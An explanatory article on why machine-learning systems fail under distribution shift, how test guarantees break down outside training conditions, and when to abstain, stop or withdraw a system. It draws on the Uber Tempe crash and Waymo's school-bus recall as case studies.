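# When AI Decisions Can Be Trusted: Failure Outside Training Experience and Knowing When to Switch a System Off

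## What trusting a learned system involves

Machine learning is a way of programming a computer by example. To build a program that recognises pedestrians or bad loans, developers give it many past cases with the right answers instead of writing out the rules, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers come close to those. Programs built this way now drive cars, trade shares and help to diagnose disease, and they often meet conditions that their examples did not cover. In October 2016 Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, said in the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* that he would like an AI system to monitor its situation, detect whether its environment has changed and, if it can no longer work reliably, "provide an alert and perhaps shift to a safety mode". In the article's example, a driverless car in heavy traffic on a foggy night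 calls for a human driver to take control.

Each part of that statement is a separate problem. A system can detect a harmless change, or become unreliable when nothing around it seems to have changed. A safety mode helps only if someone has built one that is actually safer.

### How a system learns, and what a test measures

A training example consists of an input, written x, and the right answer for it, which the field calls a label and writes y. For a spam filter, x is the text of a message and y is "spam" or "not spam". Training searches for a function f that turns inputs into answers. A loss function l grades how bad each answer f(x) is given the true label, and the training procedure changes f in small steps so as to bring down the average loss over the n examples:

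(1/n) × [ l(f(x₁), y₁) + l(f(x₂), y₂) + … + l(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, as *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains. The developers want to minimise the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population of cases from which the examples came. Nobody can collect that whole population, so they minimise the empirical risk and hope that the risk falls too.

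A large enough program can score perfectly on its training examples by, in effect, storing each one with its label, and still do badly on new cases. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training begins. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes this split into a training set and a test set as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Because the training procedure does not use the test examples, the average loss on them is a fair estimate of the risk, subject to sampling error, but only for the population that supplied both sets. Hardt adds that test scores can give a skewed picture of what a model can do, and that results transfer poorly from such tests to the real world for many reasons.

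That population, with the frequency of each kind of case in it, is the training distribution. It depends on how the data was collected, and it may not match any place where the system would be used. The textbook describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of mostly older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it asked students on a university campus to give blood as the healthy group. A system could easily have told the two groups apart, since they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a held-out test too, because the held-out samples would have come from the same patients and students. In a clinic, a healthy man of seventy would then have been an out-of-distribution input, meaning a case of a kind that was rare or absent in the training distribution.

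### The operating domain

People define a system's operating domain by stating the roads, weather, markets or patients for which they intend it to work, whereas its training distribution is a property of its data. Vehicle engineers have the most developed version of the idea, which they call the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body, defines it as the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed, including limits of weather, geography and time of day and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD* gives the examples of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic, fair weather and with good lane markings, and a vehicle that runs only inside a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. A draft United Nations rule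 on automated driving would require manufacturers to describe these conditions, including road types, speed limits, lighting and the other road users they expect, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

A written operating domain is always coarser than the training data. "Fair weather", for example, includes a low winter sun on a wet road, but the training data may contain very few such scenes. A car can therefore be well inside its operating domain and still meet an out-of-distribution input. This is one reason a written domain is not enough to establish whether the system will work there.

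*Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, says the developer must show that the vehicle drives safely within the domain's stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. It can do this by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. A developer who cannot show enough safety within the stated conditions should consider narrowing them. This approach is close to Weller's, but it names the conditions beforehand.

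### Three ways in which the world can differ from the examples

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training examples and those it meets in use. The usual way to sort such shifts starts from the probability p(x, y) of meeting an input x whose right answer is y. That probability factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

p(x) is how often an input occurs, p(y) is how often an answer is the right one, and the vertical bar means "given". *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives the three standard kinds of shift by holding one factor fixed while another changes.

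In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. The textbook's example is a program that has learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the program was not trained on cartoons.

Label shift, which some authors call prior probability shift, is a change in how often each outcome occurs while cases of each outcome look the same as before. Suppose that 80% of patients with flu have both fever and cough, as do 20% of patients with other complaints. If one patient in ten has flu, the probability that a patient with both symptoms has it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. In an epidemic where half the patients have flu, that probability rises to 80%. A program trained in the quiet months would still classify these patients as probably not having flu.

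Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers while the mix of inputs stays the same. People in different parts of the United States use different names for soft drinks, so a translation program's correct word for one region is wrong in another. Concept shift also happens over time, as diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the meanings of job titles change.

Real changes mix these kinds, and the distinction matters mostly because it affects what someone monitoring the system can detect. New inputs are visible as they arrive, but concept shift may not be visible at all. The textbook gives an extreme case in which every input stays exactly as common as before but every label flips, so that all "cats" are now "dogs". Only the correct answers would reveal this change, and in practice they often arrive late (whether a borrower repays) or are expensive to get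 (a second doctor's reading). The same example shows why no method can guarantee good performance under every possible shift. Theorists have to assume something about how the old and new situations are related. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) is a recent attempt that seeks to bound a model's error in the new setting using its error in the old one and a measure of how much the two settings differ.

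Using a system can also cause the shift. The textbook gives the example of a lender whose model links Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender grants loans on that basis, applicants notice and buy Oxfords, so shoes no longer predict who will repay, even though they did when the developers tested the model.

### Four questions inside one

The question "Can this system be trusted?" combines four questions, and the answer to any one of them can be good while the answers to the other three are bad.

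A held-out test measures only a system's average accuracy, which depends on the mix of cases. For example, a detector that recognises every pedestrian in clear air and none in fog scores 98% on 1,000 test scenes if 20 of them are foggy. The same program scores 70% in a valley where 300 scenes in 1,000 are foggy. The 98% score was accurate for the test scenes, but it did not show that all the errors occurred in fog.

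Trust also depends on whether the system's confidence falls when its answers become unreliable. Zoubin Ghahramani, a colleague of Weller's, told the University of Cambridge that when machines are unsure "we want them to tell us". One way to do this is to add a stage in which the system checks its own certainty and reports the result. This is useful even if it doesn't make the system more accurate. Two diagnostic programs might each misjudge 50 patients in 1,000. If one reports low confidence for 45 of those 50, a doctor can look at them again, but if the other is equally confident about all 1,000, the doctor doesn't know which to recheck. Some uncertainty is unavoidable even on familiar cases, because two patients with identical symptoms can have different diseases, and more training data won't change that.

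Whether anyone would notice if the system got worse depends on people and procedures as much as on software. In *AI Accidents* (2021), Arnold and Toner, of a Washington research centre on technology policy, distinguish failures of robustness, in which unusual inputs make a system malfunction, from failures of assurance, in which nobody can adequately monitor or control it while it runs. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021) lists ordinary changes in hospitals that can spoil a prediction without producing an error message, including a routine update of the records software that changes what a variable means, a more sensitive laboratory test and a merger with rural practices. It recommends that clinicians report when a model's output departs from their own judgment, and that a governance committee act on the reports.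 Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, goes further, arguing in a set of slides, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, that nobody should deploy AI without ensuring that the human organisation around it is highly reliable. Few organisations outside air traffic control or nuclear power could show that they meet this standard.

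The remaining question is whether there is a safer fallback for when the learned system stops: a person, a simpler controller or a halt. Without a prepared fallback, even a perfect alarm is of little use. Dietterich treats granting autonomy as a form of trust that carries obligations, including returning control to the human team when the system cannot do what the team needs. If the human team itself has broken down, a case designers can easily forget, he wants the system to abort the mission and switch to a safe backup plan.

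### Three scales of switching off

"Switching off" can mean declining one decision, ending one run, or withdrawing a whole deployment.

The smallest step is abstention, in which the system or its user declines to decide a single case and passes it to a person or a simpler procedure, while the system continues with the next case. A developer can set a numerical rule for when to abstain or leave it to judgment. Ending a run means stopping a system in the middle of its work, as when a driverless car pulls over or a trading firm uses a kill switch to cancel an algorithm's orders and block new ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*, text of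 July 2026).

Withdrawing a system means taking it out of use, everywhere or at one site, until somebody decides to bring it back. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital withdrew a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after the pandemic changed the hospital's patient population and the program began to raise false alerts. Having the program abstain on individual cases would have worked poorly, because the link between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed for patients in general. Withdrawal is a mistake when a system fails only on a few recognisable cases, which a doctor could take over one at a time.

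Stopping an automated system has drawbacks at every scale. Weller, who worked in trading before he returned to research, said in the University of Cambridge's *In tech we trust* in 2018 that automated algorithms typically make markets tighter and more responsive, and that liquid markets, in which people can readily buy and sell, are good for society. A firm that stops its algorithms removes some of these benefits, although the flash crash of 2010 showed the harm algorithms can do when they react to one another. A car that halts becomes an obstacle on the road. In May 2026 a drafting document for the United Nations driving rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaced the phrase "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The newer wording is more accurate because it means only that the risk is lower.

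Deciding whether to stop a system therefore means comparing the harm of continuing with the harm of the fallback. Suppose a program that reads scans used to miss 4 cancers in 100 and now misses 7. If the doctors who would replace it miss 10, more patients would die if the hospital stopped the program, so it should keep it running while somebody repairs it. If the doctors miss 5, the hospital should stop the program, provided they have time to read the scans. The rise from 4 missed cancers to 7 is a reason to investigate, but it is not enough to decide whether to stop. The comparison should also include false alarms, raised while a system is working acceptably, because each one that leads to a stop causes the harm of the fallback and prevents nothing.

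Governments adopted the United Nations regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation also relies on a comparison. UN News (2026) reports that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must keep monitoring it after deployment. A decision to hand over control must compare the human and the machine in the same conditions. Fog shortens a driver's view as well as degrading a camera's image, so a car's performance in fog should be compared with a driver's record in fog, not in clear weather.

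## Why good test results do not carry over to new conditions

A test on held-out examples carries a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that developers finish a system, draw n test cases independently from one distribution, and count the share that the system gets wrong. This share is the test error. The true error is the share that the system would get wrong over the whole distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the test error falls short of the true error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting that chance equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives the guarantee. With confidence 1 − δ,

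true error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the last term is √(2.996 / 20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. If the system fails on 3% of the test cases, developers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most 4.2%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. With the same 10,000 cases, raising the confidence to 99.9999% (δ = one in a million) widens the margin only to 2.6 points. The formula does not depend on the system's size or inner workings, so it holds for a network with billions of adjustable numbers and for a rule with only two.

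The developers must stop changing the system before the test, because a system tuned on the test cases will score too well on them. The cases must also be independent. Ten thousand video frames from 100 drives are closer to 100 independent cases than to 10,000, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. With 100 independent cases, the margin of error is 12 points.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far a system's average test error is likely to stray from its expected error under the conditions the test cases came from. If the system is used under different conditions, its error may differ, and a larger test only measures the error under the original conditions more precisely. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often assume that training, test and run-time data all come from the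 same distribution. This closed-world assumption rarely holds for a road or a hospital over several years.

### A bound for the new setting

Theorists have tried to repair the guarantee by adding terms for the difference between the settings. The best-known result is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and covers systems that choose between two answers:

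error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½d + λ

The distance d depends on the kind of rule that the developers are training. Any two rules of that kind may disagree with each other at different rates in the old setting and the new one, and ½d is the largest difference between those rates that any pair can produce. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old error and new error that any single rule of that kind can achieve.

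The proof compares the trained rule, h, with the best joint rule, h*. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate there is at most ½d higher than in the old setting. In the old setting, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their old errors. Adding these up gives the bound. With an old error of 3%, a ½d of 5 points and a λ of 4%, the new error is at most 12%.

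Developers can estimate the distance d without knowing any right answers. They mix unlabelled inputs from both settings and train a second program to tell which setting each input came from. If the best program does hardly better than guessing, d is small. The estimate is rough, because finding the best program takes an impractical amount of computation for most useful kinds of rule. The theorem adds a correction for finite samples, which grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a kind of rule is. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled inputs from each setting, the correction alone is 68 percentage points at 95% confidence. Large neural networks are far more flexible than that, so their developers can't get a usable number from the bound.

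The more basic difficulty is that λ contains an error rate in the new setting, which nobody can measure without knowing the right answers there. In the textbook example from the previous section, every "cat" becomes a "dog". The inputs are unchanged, so d is zero, and the trained rule may have had no errors before the change. But any rule that is right about a photograph under the old labels is wrong about it under the new ones, so λ is 100% and the bound permits total failure. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that even a distance of zero may not be enough.

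Ben-David and colleagues assume that a single rule does well in both settings. This is reasonable for their example of a spam filter passed to a new user, since people mostly agree about what spam is. Anyone who doubts the assumption has to collect labels from the new setting, but then the bound is hardly needed, because 1,000 labelled cases are enough to measure the system's error there directly, to within 3.9 percentage points. The theorem is useful because it shows what someone must assume to make a claim about unfamiliar conditions.

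### How a well-tested rule goes wrong

Even when a single rule would work well in both the training conditions and the new ones, training may not find it. Training lowers the average loss, and it can do so using any feature that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to the object being labelled. Suppose that 95% of the waterbirds in a photograph collection are on water and 95% of the land birds are on land. The background fills most of each picture, while the bill and feet take up a few pixels. A rule that uses only the background is easy to find and gets 95% of the training photographs right, which leaves little loss for further training to remove. It scores about the same on held-out photographs from the same collection. In a park where half the birds of each kind are on grass and half are on water, the rule is right half the time.

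Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. The blood test would also have used a shortcut if it had told patients from students by their age. Shortcuts are hard to catch because they improve results on the held-out test as much as they do in training.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets for measuring the effects of distribution shift, one of which asks a model to identify toxic online comments. A standard model classified 92.2% of comments correctly on average, but only 56.0% in the demographic group where it did worst. This gap looks like the result of a shortcut in which the model treats the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity, though the figures alone do not prove it.

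The same results illustrate a second cause, underspecification, in which several rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers on other data. If every waterbird in the collection had been on water, a rule based on the background and a rule based on the bill would both have scored 100%, in training and on the test. Which rule the model learned would then have depended on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training. Koh and colleagues trained each model at least three times. For the toxicity model, the standard deviation between runs was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for accuracy on the worst group. Some of the larger spread is due to the small size of the groups, but the runs would have looked interchangeable to anyone comparing them by average accuracy.

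A company that retrains a system on the same data and gets the same test score may still deploy one that follows a different rule than before. Choosing the best-scoring of several candidates doesn't help if they differ mainly in how they behave under conditions the test leaves out.

The third cause concerns confidence. A classifier computes a score f for each possible answer and turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

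confidence in answer k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … + e^(f_K))

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network puts high confidence in one answer when an input resembles nothing in the training data, where ideally its confidences would even out. A ReLU network is built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. These units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input.

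If we multiply all the numbers in an input by a growing factor α, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. From there on, each score changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the fastest-rising score gains a steadily larger lead over the others. With two possible answers, a lead of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a lead of 5 gives 99.3%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. The confidence approaches 100% for almost every starting input, even though the training data contained nothing like these cases. Dividing all the scores by a fixed number, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays this rise in confidence.

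Experiments have also found high confidence on unfamiliar images, although the theorem does not strictly cover images, because pixel brightness has a maximum and cannot be scaled up forever. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cars and birds. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of those classes, 80% on pictures of house numbers, and 83% on random noise. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images, but still high enough that a user would think the network was fairly sure. When the researchers searched near the noise images for patterns that raised the network's confidence, the average reached 100%.

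They then trained the network to spread its confidence evenly across the classes when given noise. Its confidence on noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes, without reducing its accuracy. But its confidence on photographs from a related collection with different classes stayed at 76%. Training against one kind of unfamiliar input did little for inputs that looked more like the familiar ones, which a deployed system is more likely to encounter. This is why separate methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs exist.

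### What researchers measured

A model's accuracy can fall even when the only change is a new test set made in the same way as the old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set for ImageNet, then the leading benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. They took images from the same website and a similar period, gave paid annotators the original instructions, and kept 10,000 images. Every model they tried did worse on the new images, in most cases by 11 to 14 percentage points, of which sampling error could explain about one. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop equal to about five years of progress on the benchmark.

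Recht and colleagues concluded that the models scored lower on the new test set because its images were a little harder. They recovered the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. If the drop had come from a decade of researchers tuning their models to the old test set, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. But they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

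Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the difference to how Recht's team matched the difficulty of the two sets. The team used the share of annotators who agreed that an image showed the object named, which is a noisy measure with only about ten annotators per image. Because the pool of new candidates contained more unclear images than ImageNet did, more of its high scores were due to chance. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 annotators, average agreement was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Anzaku (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, mentions another possible cause, that the two sets differ in how many of their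 images fit several labels.

The correction weakens the claim that the models were fragile, but it is less reassuring for anyone who relies on test scores. Careful researchers tried to reproduce a set of conditions, and a small mismatch that they could not see in their own data accounted for about eight points of accuracy. Few companies that take a product to a new city will control the conditions as closely.

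The WILDS datasets contain larger changes, taken from real applications. Koh and colleagues compared models trained on data that covered the test conditions with models trained on data that did not. Four of their results follow.

| Task | What is new | Accuracy if training covered the test conditions | Accuracy if it did not | Same test conditions for both figures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | No |
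| Finding wheat heads in field photographs | Place and time | 63.3% | 49.6% | Yes |
| Classifying land use from satellite images (worst region) | Year | 48.6% | 32.3% | Yes |
| Completing program code (method and class names) | Software project | 75.4% | 67.9% | No |

The last column matters because a new place may simply be harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and densely packed heads are hard to tell apart whatever a model was trained on. The wheat and land-use comparisons rule this out by testing both models on the new conditions. The model trained on a mixture of old and new conditions did much better there, so a better rule was available that ordinary training on the old data had not found. This suggests that λ was not the main obstacle in these two cases. The tumour result is the most striking, but it does not establish whether the drop came from harder conditions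 or from the model's training, and the model's accuracy varied by 5 to 6 points between training runs.

Koh and colleagues chose datasets that had such drops in performance, so none of this shows how common the drops are. They left out several real shifts that lowered performance only slightly, including one in which a driving system had to recognise objects in different locations.

They also tried three training methods designed to cope with shift. One of these, CORAL, tries to shrink the distance d by training a network to represent data from different sources similarly. Its accuracy on the tumour slides was 59.5%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. The methods clearly helped only on the toxic comments, where the best one raised accuracy for the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the average of 92.2%.

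A shift can make a system's confidence less reliable as well as reduce its accuracy. A system is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether models stay well calibrated under a shift. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, including blur, each at five strengths. To score a model, they sorted its answers into bins by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

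For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the median gap across the distorted sets was 12.7 points, and on the worst quarter of them it was at least 28.8 points. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a number chosen on undistorted held-out examples, reduced the median gap to 4.9 points. The proportional reduction was smaller on the worst quarter, where the gap was still at least 18.0 points. An ensemble, which averages the answers of ten networks trained from different random starts, did better. Its median gap was 3.7 points, and the gap on its worst quarter started at 11.0. Underspecification may partly explain this advantage, since networks that agree on familiar inputs can disagree on strange ones, and averaging their answers then lowers the confidence. The methods ranked differently on data about online advertisements, where temperature scaling was worse than no correction and ensembles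 were only average.

### Whether scale solves the problem

The models in these experiments date from 2021 or earlier. They were small by 2026 standards and trained on narrow data, so their drops in performance are little guide to how much a current system's performance would drop. The usual reply to this research is that larger models and training sets have solved the problem. Much of the web's text and imagery is now training data, including fog, cartoons and foreign road signs, so fewer conditions fall outside the training distribution.

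The older results partly support this. On the new CIFAR-10 test set that Recht and colleagues made alongside their ImageNet one, the weakest model lost 12.5 points of accuracy and the strongest lost 2.9, so better models were also more robust. The wheat and satellite results show that adding examples from the new conditions helps a lot.

Making a model larger without adding new kinds of data helped much less. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters, the pattern detectors inside an image network, and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium and strong distortion. Artificial variety in the data is also an unreliable substitute for real variety. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Models that were robust to synthetic changes, such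 as added noise or simulated weather, were often little or no more robust to differences between real datasets. There are exceptions. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training on artificially blurred images improved results on real blurred photographs.

A very large model that does well in supposedly new conditions may have learned a rule that holds beyond its training data, or its training data may have already included those conditions. Someone who only needs the system to work in fog can ignore the difference. It matters when people use the success in fog to predict how the system will handle volcanic ash or a kind of vehicle that does not exist yet, because only the first explanation supports that prediction. Testers cannot tell the two explanations apart unless they know what the training data contained, and with a training set the size of the web, even the developers may find this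 hard to establish.

Broad data also leave gaps of different kinds. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but appears in only a few training images. The detector may also fail to learn some other sign that the data do cover, because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. More data can fill the first two gaps but not reliably the third, because the average score can stay high even when the detector has learned one sign badly. Past data also cannot include a concept shift that has not happened yet, such as a sign whose legal meaning changes next year.

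In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) still cites overconfident predictions on out-of-distribution data as a reason machine learning is hard to use where safety matters, and extends a proposed remedy from image classifiers to large language models.

Small losses of reliability matter more for agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the task, it completes 61% of 50-step tasks. If unfamiliar conditions lower its per-step accuracy to 97%, it completes 22%. Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes will do better than this, unless the unfamiliar conditions also make them worse at noticing mistakes.

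A developer who claims that scale has solved the problem can test that claim for any condition named in advance. The test requires labelled cases from that condition, collected after the training data, and a separate score for each condition instead of one average. By the formula at the start of this section, a margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 3,750 independent cases per condition. Collecting that many is feasible for night, rain and snow, but the developer cannot collect cases for conditions that nobody has thought of.

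## How self-driving cars have failed in unfamiliar situations

A self-driving car deals with each nearby object in four steps. Sensors detect the object, software classifies it (for example, as a vehicle or a pedestrian), another program predicts where it will go, and a planner chooses the car's speed and path. A mistake in one step carries over into the next, and a later step can fail to use a correct result from an earlier one. Unlike an accuracy score, a detailed crash investigation can show which step went wrong.

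The first widely known death came in May 2016. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, hit a truck trailer crossing a Florida highway. The system did not identify the trailer as an obstacle, neither it nor the driver braked, and the driver died. Trucks are common on highways, but this one was side-on across the car's path.

### Tempe, March 2018

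The best-documented case is from Tempe, Arizona, where a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system built by Uber hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road on the evening of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was well within the conditions it was designed for. Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, the road was dry and lit, and the car was within Uber's 45 mph limit for tests. None of its sensors reported a fault.

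The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. After that, the classifications came from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
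| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppresses braking for one second |
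| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The changing labels did so much damage because they affected how the software predicted an object's path. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software combined the object's earlier positions with a goal that depended on its class. It would normally predict, for example, that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, which would have shown an object moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane. Without them, it had no speed or direction to work with, only the goal for the new class, if there was one.

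The software used the class "other" for objects it had not identified. It assigned these objects no goal, treated them as standing still, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The label correctly recorded that the system did not know what an object was, but the next step turned that uncertainty into a definite prediction that the object would stay where it was.

Correctly labelling the woman as a pedestrian, which the software never did, might not have solved the problem immediately. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians from one reading to the next. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking.

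The car's emergency response was a separate fault. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected one, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would only sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

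The car's recorded speeds suggest that the one-second delay in braking made little difference by itself to whether the woman died. The software let deceleration increase by at most 5 metres per second cubed, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force. If the car had started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been roughly 25 mph. To stop completely under the original limits, the car needed about 42 metres, so it had to start braking a little more than two seconds before impact. The radar had been tracking her for over three seconds by then, but because of the prediction error, the car didn't brake while moderate braking would still have been enough.

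The Volvo's simpler, factory-installed automatic emergency brake might have saved her. It could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system disabled it while driving the car. The two companies told investigators that the systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk and found that its own system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace, so its result is optimistic.

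The operator was the last safeguard. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times towards where she had put her phone, and she looked back at the road about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. An attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a system that usually worked, without an adequate way to keep that person alert.

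Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, removed the one-second delay, and left Volvo's emergency brake on. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This shows that the sensors had collected enough information for a safe stop. The test is weaker evidence of how the new software would handle a different unexpected event, because Uber's engineers already knew about this one. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where a car needs less distance to stop.

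### A software release and the school buses

Robotaxis from Waymo, which Google's parent Alphabet owns, had a different fault. They detected school buses and often stopped for them, but then drove on too early. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side, is extended.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December 2025 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo's cars had long had features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another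 priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo did not describe the new predictions in detail, but the software presumably predicted that some stopped vehicles were about to set off, since a car can only block a vehicle that is trying to move.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A driverless Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued along the other side, past the extended stop arm.

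Waymo had deployed the August release widely by mid-September. Its monitoring detected the first known case of the fault on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such incidents. On 30 October a safety committee decided to issue a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

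The school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD), had counted more illegal passes. Its lawyers' letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listed 19 since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. At that rate, the count goes back to late August, a few weeks before most of Waymo's cars had the new release. Some of the 19 may therefore have had another cause, which would help explain why the November correction did not end the problem.

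### Austin's request and the incidents after the fix

The district demanded that Waymo keep its driverless cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. It pointed out that five of the violations had occurred after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that updates were in place. Those five violations do not necessarily show that the correction failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may not have had it yet. Four days after the district's letter, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to.

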